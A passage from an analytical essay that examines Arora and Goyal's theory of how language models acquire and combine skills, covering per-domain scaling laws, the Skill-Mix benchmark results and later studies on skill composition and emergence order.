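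Arora and Goyal partly allow for this by letting a corpus consist of several skill clusters, such as newspapers, science and code. The clusters share one list of skills, but each has its own text-pieces, and the draws only need to be random within a cluster. Dividing the corpus more finely makes this randomness assumption more believable, since mathematics texts mix mathematical skills more evenly than the whole web does. However, it also divides the mistakes among more clusters, and the theory gives no way to determine how many fall in each.

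### Charging one mistake to every skill

When a model fails on a text-piece, the theory counts the failure against all k skills, even if only one of them caused it. A model that has mastered four of the five skills a passage requires may still get the answer wrong because it is weak on the fifth. Arora and Goyal therefore call this accounting conservative and describe their measure as a lower bound on the model's true competence. This strict rule lets the theory avoid explaining what skills are or how a reader combines them.

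The effect can be large. If there are 100 equally common skills, k is 8, and a model completely lacks five skills but is perfect on the other 95, it will make mistakes on about 34% of text-pieces. Each of those 95 skills will have a recorded error rate of about 30%, because at least one of the other seven draws will be a missing skill about 30% of the time. The measure correctly gives the five missing skills an error rate of 100%, but it greatly understates the model's competence on the rest.

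Treating the measure as a lower bound allows for wrong answers from a model that has the skill, but not for right answers from a model that lacks it. A model may choose "councilmen" because that word often appears near "feared" in other texts, without working out what the pronoun refers to. Psychologists who design tests have methods that allow for both problems. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies one of them, the DINA model, to language models. DINA starts from a table of the skills that each question requires. A test-taker with all the required skills usually answers correctly but sometimes slips, while one who lacks any of them can still guess the right answer. Estimating the rates of slipping and guessing from many answers makes it possible to infer which skills are missing.

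Arda and colleagues applied a more flexible model of the same family to 3,811 language models. It estimates each language model's ability on 100 skills and accounts for the difficulty of each question. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with the language models' accuracy on new questions for the same skills, so it is feasible to separate skills by their patterns of success and failure. The method depends on the table correctly listing the skills each question requires. Three human annotators checked 780 pairings of a skill with a question, and in 84% of cases a majority agreed that the question required the skill. A competing method without named skills predicted individual answers to new questions slightly better, with 69.4% accuracy compared with 67.6%. The listed skills evidently don't capture everything that makes a question easy or hard for a language model.

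### Skills outside the guarantee

The theorem covers a share 1 − α of skills but doesn't identify them, so it can't establish that the model has a particular skill, such as recognising a dangerous drug interaction. If the share of text-pieces that need a skill is below θ, the error set can contain all of those text-pieces. For example, when k is 8, a skill that makes up 1% of all draws appears in about 7.7% of text-pieces. With θ = 0.10, the model could fail on all of them.

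The problem grows when some skills are more common than others. Arora and Goyal extend the theorem to this case, but α then refers to a share of all uses of skills instead of a share of the list. Suppose there are 10,000 skills, and the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. About 1,400 skills then account for 80% of all uses. With α = 0.2, the guarantee could cover only these and leave out the other 8,600, or 86% of the list.

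Arora and Goyal conclude that models may never learn many skills and, on some fraction of texts, may misapply the skills they do learn. They also say that more frequent skills tend to reach a given competence sooner. This makes sense because an error set of fixed size can cover every use of a rare skill but not every use of a common one.

### How the loss divides among domains

The same difficulty affects whole subjects. If mathematics makes up 1% of the text-pieces in a corpus, a model can fail on all of them and still have an overall θ of 0.05. Mathematics would contribute 0.01, and mistakes on about 4% of everything else would contribute the other 0.04. The model could even fail completely on five such subjects if it made no mistakes elsewhere. For θ alone to guarantee that the model makes mistakes on at most 10% of the mathematics, it would have to fall to 0.001. If θ halves with each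 tenfold increase in parameters and data, getting there from 0.05 would take between five and six such increases.

Arora and Goyal say their theory cannot predict how fast loss falls within each cluster. They note a lack of detailed studies of scaling laws for different kinds of text, and ask what the laws would be for mathematics or code. Several groups have since measured such laws.

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, compared the loss on 546 domains of English text and code, including web forums, academic fields and programming languages. They trained six one-billion-parameter models, each on a different corpus, and followed them from 20 billion to 150 billion training tokens. For four of the models, the logarithm of the loss typically fell 1.94 times as fast on the most improved domain as on the least improved. In a separate family of models of different sizes, the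 ratio was 2.02.

These ratios don't necessarily mean that the excess fell unevenly. Suppose the excess halves from 0.2 to 0.1 nats per token in two domains, one with an entropy of 1 nat per token and the other with 2. The logarithm of the total loss then falls 1.87 times as fast in the first, although the model has made the same progress in both. Comparing progress across domains would require an estimate of each one's entropy.

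Rising losses are clearer evidence. The entropy of a domain stays the same during training, so if the loss rises, the excess must have risen. The study's other two models were trained only on filtered web pages, from the C4 and mC4 collections. As training continued, the C4 model's loss rose on 65 domains and the mC4 model's on 43, while their losses fell on most of the others. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that the filters had removed certain kinds of text, such as discussions of dating and sexuality. Increasing model size, by contrast, lowered the loss on every domain they examined.

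A model's high loss in a domain can come from the format of the text rather than ignorance of the subject. The model trained on C4 had a loss of 12.9 nats per token on scientific papers full of typesetting commands, but only 2.6 on an overlapping collection of academic papers with different preprocessing. The gap probably reflects the format far more than any difference in scientific knowledge.

Other researchers have fitted separate laws to different kinds of text. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that code has a lower loss than natural language and gains more from added parameters, but needs much more additional data for a comparable reduction in loss. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) models the loss on a chosen domain with a Chinchilla-type formula whose coefficients depend on the proportions of the training mixture. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*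 (2026) gives an example from the programming benchmark HumanEval in which even the exponent for training data has to vary with the mixture.

The differences can also be large in fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further. *DomainPilot* (2026) reports fitted exponents of 0.085 for tasks that use a computer terminal, 0.098 for software engineering, 0.112 for mathematics and 0.548 for general chat. A larger exponent means that the loss approaches its floor faster. These figures need not apply to pre-training.

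Such laws partly fill the gap that Arora and Goyal identified. With a forecast of the loss in mathematics, one could apply the theorem to mathematics alone, using its own θ, without assuming that it improves at the average rate. But someone has to measure the relevant losses first. Applying the theorem also requires the excess loss in the domain, and calculating that again requires the domain's entropy.

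Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) also found direct evidence that training can concentrate a model's failures on rare material. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, they trained models on invented biographies of 320,000 people mixed with ordinary web text, then tested whether the models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up a quarter or less of the mixture. At 20%, its accuracy remained near zero even after it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

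They explain this by the model's limited capacity. A model that minimises its average loss should use its capacity where each additional unit lowers the loss most. Learning a rare fact lowers the average loss very little, so the capacity goes to patterns in web text instead. Their theory predicts that the minimum frequency for learning a fact falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.283. They measured 1.152, which means that doubling the model's size slightly more than halves the required frequency. They found a similar threshold for calculating the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to facts about people.

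The model failed to learn the biographies because there were so many, even though they made up a large part of the mixture. A larger model, with 410 million parameters, learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up as much as 30% of the mixture. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies at random, so that each remaining one appeared twice as often, the larger model's accuracy rose to 37%. Learning depended on how often each fact appeared, and a domain's share of the text is only a rough guide to that. In the corpus for the OLMo 2 models, less than 0.1% of tokens come from Wikipedia, but other web pages repeat many of the same facts.

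The experiments used small models and mostly simple facts, so the thresholds don't apply directly to skills in larger models. But they give a reason to take the arbitrary error set seriously. Minimising the average loss favours common material, so a model's remaining mistakes are likely to fall disproportionately on rare facts and skills, where the theorem's guarantee is weakest.

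## From single skills to combinations: the argument

A model can be good at each of two skills and still fail when a question needs both. Suppose a story begins: "Anna had four eggs and Ruth had six. Anna asked Ruth for help because she had dropped half of hers." To work out how many eggs fell, a reader has to decide who "she" is and then halve the right number. A model that halves numbers reliably will still answer three instead of two if it takes "she" to be Ruth.

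Arora and Goyal's best-known claim is that models need little extra scale to become competent at such combinations. According to their abstract, competence on combinations emerges "essentially at the same scaling and same rate" as competence on single skills. They define competence in the same way for both. The model's error rate on a combination of k' skills is its error rate on text-pieces that need all of those skills and k − k' others drawn at random, so k' cannot exceed k. A mistake on a text-piece counts against every combination of the skills it needs, as well as each single skill, so a mistake on a text-piece that needs five skills also counts against ten pairs and ten triples.

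### Joining passages

The obvious way to extend the single-skill theorem to combinations is to divide each text-piece's skills into blocks and treat each block as one skill, but this weakens the guarantee. Eight skills, for example, can be divided into four pairs or two groups of four. The guarantee weakens as the number of edges per text-piece falls, and larger blocks leave fewer edges. If the model makes mistakes on 10% of text-pieces and each has two blocks, the theorem gives no limit on the error rate that holds for 80% of the groups of four. Arora and Goyal call this estimate weak and often trivial, and they replace it with one based on longer passages.

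To study pairs of skills, they divide the test text at random into sets of two text-pieces and join each set into one passage, keeping only the original questions. If each text-piece needs eight skills, the joined passage needs sixteen. They view these as eight random pairs and treat each pair as a composite skill. The joined passages and composite skills form a new graph. Each passage has eight edges, as each text-piece did in the original graph, so the theorem applies unchanged. For combinations of k' skills, they join k' text-pieces and again get k composite skills per passage, where k is the number of skills each text-piece needs.

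A passage made by joining k' text-pieces counts as a mistake if the model gets any question in it wrong, so if a share θ of text-pieces contain mistakes, up to k'θ of the joined passages do. A better model can offset this increase. If the average loss on a text-piece's questions falls from δ to δ/k', the average total loss for a joined passage is δ. Arora and Goyal conclude that a model with loss δ/k' has the same guaranteed curve for combinations of k' skills as a model with loss δ has for single skills.

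If the excess halves with each tenfold increase in parameters and data, the size of the combination doubles each time. A model that was adequate on single skills becomes equally adequate on pairs, then groups of four, then groups of eight. Arora (2023) summarized this as "K doubles" in the talk *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*. Reaching groups of eight takes three tenfold increases in both parameters and data, or about a million times the computation, so the abstract's phrase "same scaling" understates the scaling required. The inequality behind the theory guarantees only that errors fall with the square root of the excess. If they fell no faster than that, each doubling would take about two tenfold increases instead of one.

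Parameters and training data both have to grow. Arora and Goyal mention only parameters in their list of conclusions, as does *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a later paper that builds on their framework. But under the scaling law Arora and Goyal quote, increasing a Chinchilla-sized model's parameters tenfold without adding data reduces its excess loss by only about 18%.

The table below applies the method to one fixed model that makes mistakes on 5% of text-pieces, each of which needs eight skills. The limits hold for at least 80% of combinations of each size. The limits in the third column come from solving the theorem's condition numerically, and the last column comes from a simpler calculation that Arora and Goyal do not make.

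| Skills in the combination, k' | Joined passages with a mistake, at most | Limit on the error rate from joining | Limit from the average within one text-piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 31% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 56% | 25% |
| 8 | 40% | 98% | 25% |

### Whether the skills work together

Joining two unrelated passages does not create a question that requires both. Suppose one is about the councilmen and the other is a recipe that calls for half of six eggs. A model that answers a question about each gets credit for the pair "pronoun resolution and halving", although it has not solved anything like the problem of Anna and Ruth.

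Arora and Goyal do not specify how to group the skills of a joined passage into combinations. If the grouping is random and k is 8, all the skills in a combination come from the same original text-piece 47% of the time for pairs, 0.8% of the time for groups of four, and about once in 550 million for groups of eight. The definition requires one text-piece to need all the skills in a combination, so larger random combinations meet it less often.

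When k' divides k evenly, one can respect the definition by grouping only skills from the same text-piece. The proof still works because every skill is an independent draw, and the limits in the third column of the table then apply to combinations within one text-piece. But joining is no longer necessary, because averaging gives a better limit for every combination of two or more skills in the table.

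If there is enough text, the error rate averaged over all pairs of skills is θ, for the same reason as with single skills. The same is true for combinations of every size up to k. If θ is 5%, at most a fifth of the combinations of a given size can have an error rate above 25%.

Within the framework, then, average competence on combinations equals average competence on single skills at the same loss, with no further scaling. This is stronger than the corollary and closer to the wording of the abstract. But it is less of a discovery than it seems, because the framework tests each skill only alongside seven others and counts a mistake against every skill the text-piece needs. A model that could not combine skills would therefore have poor measured competence on single skills too.

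Even this version assumes that the questions require using the skills together. A text-piece can need both irony and arithmetic but test them with two separate questions. Arora, Goyal and others later pointed out in *Skill-Mix* (2023) that the theory did not have to specify what it means to "combine" skills. The theorem is therefore very general, but it applies equally to the question about the eggs and to two easier questions asked one after the other. If the cloze questions do require the skills together, a low θ is good evidence that the model can use them together. That conclusion depends on the assumption about the questions, not on the random graph.

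For combinations of more than k skills, the only method left is joining text-pieces, which no longer shows anything about whether the model can use all the skills together. Suppose that an ordinary text-piece needs three skills, roughly the number that Arda and colleagues' labels gave for benchmark questions. A combination of eight skills then has to be spread over at least three text-pieces. We can keep doubling k' in the formula, but for combinations of more than three skills, the guarantee is about answering several unrelated questions correctly in a row.

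### Combinations that the training text never contained

The claim attracted attention because most large combinations cannot have occurred in training. Arora and Goyal suppose that there are 10,000 skills and that a model trained on 10¹⁰ tokens, roughly the amount used for GPT-2, is already proficient on single skills. After three tenfold increases, a larger model trained on 10¹³ tokens should be proficient on most of the (10⁴)⁸, or 10³², combinations of eight skills.

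They use the inequality 10¹⁰ × 10⁸ ≪ (10⁴)⁸ to show that the corpus is too small. The factor of 10⁸ stands for eight tenfold increases, but their example has only three, so the factor should be 10³. The conclusion still holds, since both 10¹⁸ and 10¹³ are far below 10³².

The argument also holds under less favourable assumptions. If the order of the skills doesn't matter, the number of combinations drops to about 2.5 × 10²⁷. Even if a new text-piece began at every one of the 10¹³ tokens and each needed 30 skills instead of eight, the corpus would contain fewer than 10²⁰ combinations of eight, about one in 40 million of those possible.

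Small combinations, by contrast, would mostly appear in the corpus. If the corpus consists of 250-token paragraphs that each need eight skills, it has 4 × 10¹⁰ text-pieces. With 10,000 equally common skills, the average pair would occur about 22,000 times and the average triple about 13 times, but fewer than 1% of groups of four would occur at all. The first doubling in the corollary, from single skills to pairs, therefore involves hardly any new combinations.

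The result also depends on the number of skills. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* (2024) illustrates the argument with 1,000 skills and says there are a trillion possible groups of four. In that article Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, reasons that a model that can combine four of these skills "must be doing generalization". But if order doesn't matter, there are only about 41 billion groups, and under the previous paragraph's assumptions each would occur about 70 times in a corpus of 10¹³ tokens. His inference would require more skills, larger groups or a smaller corpus.

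Unseen combinations are also hard to test. The theorem requires far more passages than skills, and once passages are joined, each combination counts as a skill. For groups of eight, the guarantee therefore applies to an imaginary stream of far more than 10²⁷ passages. Almost none of these combinations occurs in any existing text, so nobody can measure a model's competence on one by searching a held-out corpus. Someone has to write the passages or ask a model to produce them.

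### Slingshot generalization

Arora and Goyal attribute the success on unseen combinations to what they call slingshot generalization. In their thought experiment, language has S skills and every text uses exactly one, so a corpus of D tokens contains D/S tokens for each skill. According to the scaling law, a model trained on the whole corpus has an excess loss proportional to 1/D^0.28, and they take this as its average error over the skills. A model of the same size trained only on the text for one skill would have an error proportional to (S/D)^0.28, which is larger by a factor of S^0.28. With 10,000 skills, that factor is about 13.

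A rough rule in classical learning theory is that the error after training on n examples is about 1/√n, so a skill with only D/S tokens should have an error of about √(S/D). The scaling law predicts a lower error than this once S is much greater than D^0.44, which is about 500,000 for a corpus of 10¹³ tokens. The two don't conflict for a list of 10,000 skills, but they would if each of the 50 million pairs counted as a separate skill.

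Arora and Goyal say this only appears to violate learning theory. The classical estimate assumes that the learner starts with nothing that would help with the task, whereas a network trained on all the text can apply what it has learned from one skill to another. They compare this to learning a sixth language, which is easier than learning a second. In learning theory's terms, the model has an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit its training data equally well.

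The thought experiment assumes this transfer between skills without deriving it. If a corpus covered 10,000 invented games whose rules had nothing in common, learning one game would not help with another. Training on all of them together would then offer no advantage, and the loss on the mixture would depend on how much text there was about each game. A scaling law fitted to such a corpus would have a much larger data term. The factor of 13 also depends on a corpus for one skill following the same formula and coefficients as a corpus for all of them, but measured laws for code and other kinds of text differ from the general one.

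The theorem about combinations depends on the scaling law in the same way. It assumes a low error rate on held-out text and describes how the errors can be distributed. Arora and Goyal acknowledge this when they write that the theory has the "luxury of ignoring issues of training and generalization". Suppose a model had learned only the exact combinations in its training text. With 10,000 skills and eight per text-piece, nearly every held-out text-piece needs a combination that never occurred in training, so the model would fail on almost all of them and its θ would be close to 1. A model with θ = 0.05 must therefore already handle new combinations. The measured loss on held-out text establishes this, provided the text mixes skills as freely as the theory assumes.

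Specialised skills probably don't combine that freely. If real text mostly repeats familiar combinations, a low held-out loss is weaker evidence of generalisation. The guarantee also weights combinations by how often text requires them, so a model could fail every time on a very rare one without affecting the curve.

Arora and Goyal look for the explanation outside the theorem. They compare the model to a child in Noam Chomsky's poverty of the stimulus argument, which holds that children hear too little speech to learn a language from it and so must be born with a universal grammar. A language model starts from random numbers, yet it also seems to manage with too little data. Arora and Goyal attribute this to the scaling laws. But a scaling law only describes how the loss falls, not what in the network or its training produces the improvement.

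### Later theories and reception

Two formal follow-ups add an account of how skills are learned or combined, which Arora and Goyal do not give. In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, Liao, Chang and Hong (2024) model a learner that acquires a skill when it meets a text in which that skill is the only one it doesn't know. The learner understands a text if it has learned every skill in it, so by definition it can handle new combinations of known skills. Larger combinations are still harder, because the learner might lack any of the additional skills. Under their formula, a learner that has mastered 95% of skills understands 95% of texts when texts need an average of one skill, but only 67% when they need an average of eight.

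*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats combining skills as a separate requirement. In its theory, skills are linked to each other, and a language model can do a task only when it can compose every pair of skills the task needs. A model could then know all the skills and still fail, as in the story of the eggs. The two theories disagree about whether combining skills takes anything beyond the skills themselves, and Arora and Goyal's theorem cannot settle the disagreement because it would hold in either case.

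The joining step seems to have drawn little published criticism. Quanta Magazine quotes Bubeck as saying that the theory's assumptions "are not crazy by any means" and that the team had proved that models can combine building blocks never combined before. The theorem proves less, since it applies only to a model whose held-out loss has already fallen. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the work the most rigorous method he had seen for showing that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot", a program that repeats patterns without regard to meaning. His reason was that GPT-4 can write text combining skills and topics that almost certainly never appeared together in its training data, which is a claim about an experiment rather than the theorem. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot", declined to comment, citing a lack of time.

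## Combinations of skills in real models

Hinton's remark was based on *Skill-Mix*, a test that Dingli Yu, Arora, Goyal and others published in 2023. It measures whether a chatbot can combine several skills in one short text. The theorem about joined passages cannot establish this.

### The Skill-Mix test

Yu and colleagues compiled 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, and 100 topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and the Ottoman Empire. Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it probably appeared in the training data of any large model. For each question, they draw k' skills (k in their notation) and one topic at random, and ask the model for a text that shows all the skills in at most k' − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence must show two or more skills. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example, and the model can revise its answer once.

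One question required a text about dueling that illustrated metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is usually true to a particular case). GPT-4 wrote as a duelist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" and victory as certain as the fall of an object. The duelist claims to be nimble because most renowned duelists are, and blames any defeat on uneven ground. The researchers took more than seven minutes, on average, to answer each four-skill question they tried themselves.

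A text earns one point for each skill it shows and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping within the length limit. GPT-4 graded each text three times, a majority vote decided each point, and the researchers spot-checked the grades. Most models had three attempts at each of 100 combinations, and only the best attempt counted. The table shows the share of combinations that earned full marks.

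| Skills requested, k' | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, harsher version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 5 | not tested | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 6 | not tested | not tested | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The harsher version gives no credit for a skill that the text mentions by name. For example, GPT-3.5 named self-serving bias instead of illustrating it when it wrote that "a self serving bias consumed their thoughts". This version also leaves out 17 skills that are common in web text. These changes lower GPT-3.5's score for combining three skills from 0.20 to 0.04.

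Counting the best of three attempts gives higher scores than a user would see from a single attempt. If at least one attempt succeeded on 29% of six-skill combinations, the success rate of a single attempt is between 10% and 29%. Arora told Quanta Magazine that GPT-4 passed six-skill tests about 10% to 15% of the time.

The three LLaMA-2 models, which share their training data, give some evidence that larger models combine more skills. With two skills, the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.05, 0.22 and 0.28. With three skills, the middle model scored 0.05 and the largest 0.02, which contradicts the paper's claim that the larger model always did better. The difference is only three texts in a hundred, and it disappeared when naming a skill earned no credit. The prediction that k' doubles requires more data as well as more parameters, so these results cannot test it. Size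 is also a poor guide to scores across model families. Falcon-180B-Chat has more than twice the parameters of the largest LLaMA-2, but scored 0.27 with two skills and 0.00 with three.

All these models date from 2023. *Skill Neologisms* used Skill-Mix again in 2026, with GPT-5 as the grader, but only on a model with 3 billion parameters. There seem to be no published Skill-Mix scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so evidence about them has to come from other tests.

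### How far to trust the grades

LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded much more generously than GPT-4, especially within its own family. It gave itself 0.90, 0.47 and 0.40 for two, three and four skills, where GPT-4 gave it 0.28, 0.02 and 0.00. Yu and colleagues found a similar but smaller bias in the GPT family. A writer and a grader with the same parameters can share a wrong idea of what counts as a red herring, even if the model has no memory of writing the texts, which was Arora's defense of GPT-4's grading of its own work. It is somewhat reassuring that LLaMA-2 gave GPT-4 a score of 0.27 for six skills, close to the 0.29 GPT-4 gave itself.

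Human grading was not a firm standard either. Five researchers in language processing graded five of GPT-4's four-skill texts. On a single point, worth 0 or 1, their grades had an average standard deviation of 0.26, and GPT-4's grade differed from their mean by about the same amount. The researchers were stricter than the models about whether a text made sense. A six-skill text needs nine points for full marks, so slightly stricter grading on each point could lower the score considerably.

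Skill-Mix also differs from the situation that Arora and Goyal's theory describes. The theory concerns a pre-trained model that answers questions about existing text without being told which skills it needs. Skill-Mix gives chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions, a list of defined skills to use in writing. A person may recognise irony without being able to write it, or produce a red herring on request but miss one in an argument. High scores therefore show that a model can combine skills in writing, but they support the theory only if this ability improves together with the ability to apply skills when reading.

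### Whether the combinations were new

To find out whether GPT-4 could have seen its combinations in training, Yu and colleagues estimated how often a random combination occurs in a large corpus. They used RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data for LLaMA. They sampled passages of three sentences and asked GPT-4 whether each one showed a given skill or concerned a given topic. With the 17 common skills removed, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. The corpus has at most 5 × 10¹⁰ sentences, each of which could begin a passage. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages that contain a particular combination is at most

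0.0144^k' × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰

This value is about 4.7 for four skills, so success with four is weak evidence of novelty. It drops to 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six.

An average of 0.07 passages per combination means that at most 7% of five-skill combinations occur in the corpus. In the harsher version, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of combinations. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, the remaining 5% would be new, which is about two-fifths of its successes. Yu and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that more than a third were new. For six skills, at most 0.1% of combinations occur in the corpus and GPT-4 earned full marks on 8%, so nearly all its successes would be new.

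The five-skill estimate has very little margin for error. A five-skill answer may have four sentences, but the skill frequencies come from three-sentence passages. If a skill's frequency is proportional to passage length, the expected number rises from 0.07 to 0.29, which exceeds GPT-4's success rate, and the guarantee no longer holds. It would also fail if GPT-4's training corpus, which OpenAI has not published, were twice the size of RedPajama. The same length adjustment raises the six-skill figure only to about 0.02, still well below 0.08.

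The success rates are based on few texts. Yu and colleagues appear to have filtered their original 100 combinations instead of drawing new ones. Only about 39% of five-skill combinations and 32% of six-skill combinations avoid all 17 common skills, so the rates of 12% and 8% would correspond to about five and three successes.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Yu and colleagues checked it for pairs of skills but found it impractical to check larger groups. Skills can look nearly independent in pairs and still occur together in large groups far more often than the formula predicts. Suppose that 1% of passages come from highly rhetorical writing, and that each skill is five times as common in those passages as in passages overall. Pairs would then occur only 16% more often than under independence, which a small sample could easily miss. Groups of six would occur more than 150 times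 as often, raising the expected number of passages per combination from 0.001 to about 0.15.

This hypothetical case would remove the guarantee, but it wouldn't make copying likely. The guarantee allows for the worst case, in which GPT-4 succeeds on exactly the combinations that are in the corpus. If its success didn't depend on whether a combination was in the corpus, at least 85% of the combinations it got right would still be new. The six-skill result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 sometimes produced combinations it had never seen, while the five-skill result adds little. Novelty in this sense also leaves open the question of meaning that the phrase "stochastic parrot" originally raised.

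### Learning to combine from examples

A model could score low on combinations because it lacks the individual skills or because it cannot put them together. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) separated these explanations in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* by fine-tuning two small models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on 13,957 short texts. GPT-4 wrote the texts, each of which showed one, two or three skills and had earned full marks.

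They divided the Skill-Mix list by category and fine-tuned the models only on combinations of 53 literary and rhetorical skills. In the main test, they tested the models on new topics and on combinations of the other 48 skills, which came from fields such as logic, theory of mind and everyday physics. The table shows how often LLaMA-2-13B-Chat got full marks on these held-out skills, with GPT-4 as the grader.

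| Fine-tuning texts | 1 skill | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| One skill each | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| One or two skills each | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| One to three skills each | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Training on single skills nearly doubled the model's success rate for one skill but hardly changed it for three together. If the model had succeeded on each of three skills independently 87% of the time, it would have succeeded on all three about two-thirds of the time instead of 5%. Part of the gap comes from having to fit three skills into two sentences. But the rate rose to 37% when the training also included combinations of other skills. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model acquired a "meta-skill" of combining skills.

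This result supports, at least for writing, the later theory that treats combining skills as a separate requirement. It also shows why a single skill's score depends on how one measures it. In Arora and Goyal's framework, no question tests a skill alone. When a test does isolate a skill, the success rates for one skill and for three can differ by a factor of seventeen, as in the second row.

The paper's single-skill training texts covered all 101 skills, so the models practised the held-out skills individually but never in combination. Its description of these skills as never present in fine-tuning is therefore not quite accurate. The gains also shrink quickly when the test combines more skills than the training texts did. With five skills, the rate of full marks rose only from 0.00 to 0.02, or to 0.06 when the test drew on the whole list. Since a grader might favour models trained on its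 own writing, Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus, a model from another company, and report that the results support their findings.

They also compared two sets of training texts. One had about 10,000 texts that each used one or two skills. The other had about 8,000 texts, roughly 2,000 of which combined three skills. Training on the smaller set gave better results for every combination size from two to five skills. This agrees with Arora and Goyal's prediction that models should learn skills better from text that combines more of them, although that prediction was about pre-training.

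### The order in which tasks become possible

Skill-Mix tests finished models, so it cannot show whether combinations appear later than their parts in ordinary pre-training. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for this order in openly published models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They examined about 20 saved versions of each model from the first trillion tokens of training. Their text mentions nine models, but the main comparison includes a tenth.

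The study uses 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or translating a word. Another 38 composite tasks chain such operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task "emerges" at the first saved version of the model whose accuracy on it exceeds a fixed threshold, 80% in the main analysis.

Skills emerged in a similar order across models. The rank correlation between two models' orders (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying came first, followed by simple string operations and questions about who or what a sentence refers to. Translation and multi-step arithmetic came later. Even Amber, trained on prose, and Crystal, trained largely on code, had a correlation of 0.87.

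In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged with or after all of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. Liu and colleagues define a violation rate over every combination of composite task, part and model, but they do not report it. Counted by case, 22 of 76 (29%) have at least one violation. If each case has two parts, 25 of the 152 comparisons between a composite task and a part (16%) are in the wrong order.

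Some of these violations may come from task design. All three cases in which a composite preceded both of its parts involve finding a first letter. In the paper's examples, the simple task is to find the first letter of a whole sentence, while the composites involve finding the first letter of a single word, which may be easier.

The count also favours the hypothesis in other ways. Ties count as the right order, and two tasks tie whenever they cross the threshold between the same two saved versions. Tasks that never cross it tie for last place. Composites that reverse a word usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout, so some of them may count as correctly ordered even though the ability never appeared.

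### Why the order depends on a fixed threshold

The agreement between models is much weaker if emergence means reaching a given fraction of the model's own best score. With fixed thresholds of 50% and 80%, the average correlations were 0.86 and 0.79 (the 80% threshold required three consecutive successes). With thresholds of 50% and 80% of each model's best score, they were 0.53 and 0.50, and some pairs of models showed almost no agreement.

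Suppose that one model's accuracy on translation peaks at 20% and another's at 90%. The first reaches half its best score at 10%, perhaps early in training, when it can barely translate. The second has to reach 45%. The times at which they reach half their best scores therefore mark different levels of ability, and comparing them is little help in determining when either model learned to translate. Liu and colleagues give essentially this explanation, and add that a model crosses a fixed threshold above chance when the necessary computation starts to work.

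The correlation is probably also higher under a fixed threshold because tasks that are too hard for every model all tie for last place. A relative threshold gives a date to almost any task on which a model ever scores above zero, even if its score stays low, and those dates can vary widely. The stable order is thus an order of difficulty, in which tasks become usable. It doesn't establish that models begin to learn each task at the same relative time.

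Liu and colleagues also tried to use the model's internal activity to predict how its accuracy on a composite task would develop. They averaged this activity over prompts that the model answered correctly to get a list of numbers called a function vector, and predicted that tasks with similar vectors would have similar learning curves. Predictions based on all the other tasks were off by about 0.11 on average, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. When they used only simple tasks, the error rose to 0.24, though they could still predict the shape of the curves almost as well. They call this a composition bottleneck, because the learning curves for simple tasks alone do not determine how well a model does on the composite task.

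These tasks are mechanical operations on words, which are very different from understanding a paragraph. For such tasks, the study supports the claim that combinations of skills appear without special training, but usually after the individual skills. This is a weaker claim than the one in Arora and Goyal's abstract.

### Failures of composition in newer models

Much stronger models still lose accuracy when a task requires several skills. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) compares questions that exercise one skill over several steps with the same questions inside a longer task that needs other skills. All eight frontier models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost between 4% and 10% in accuracy. The losses were largest in planning, but they also occurred in logic, where the models had almost perfect scores on the separate questions. A longer task also has more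 to keep track of, so the loss may not come entirely from combining skills.

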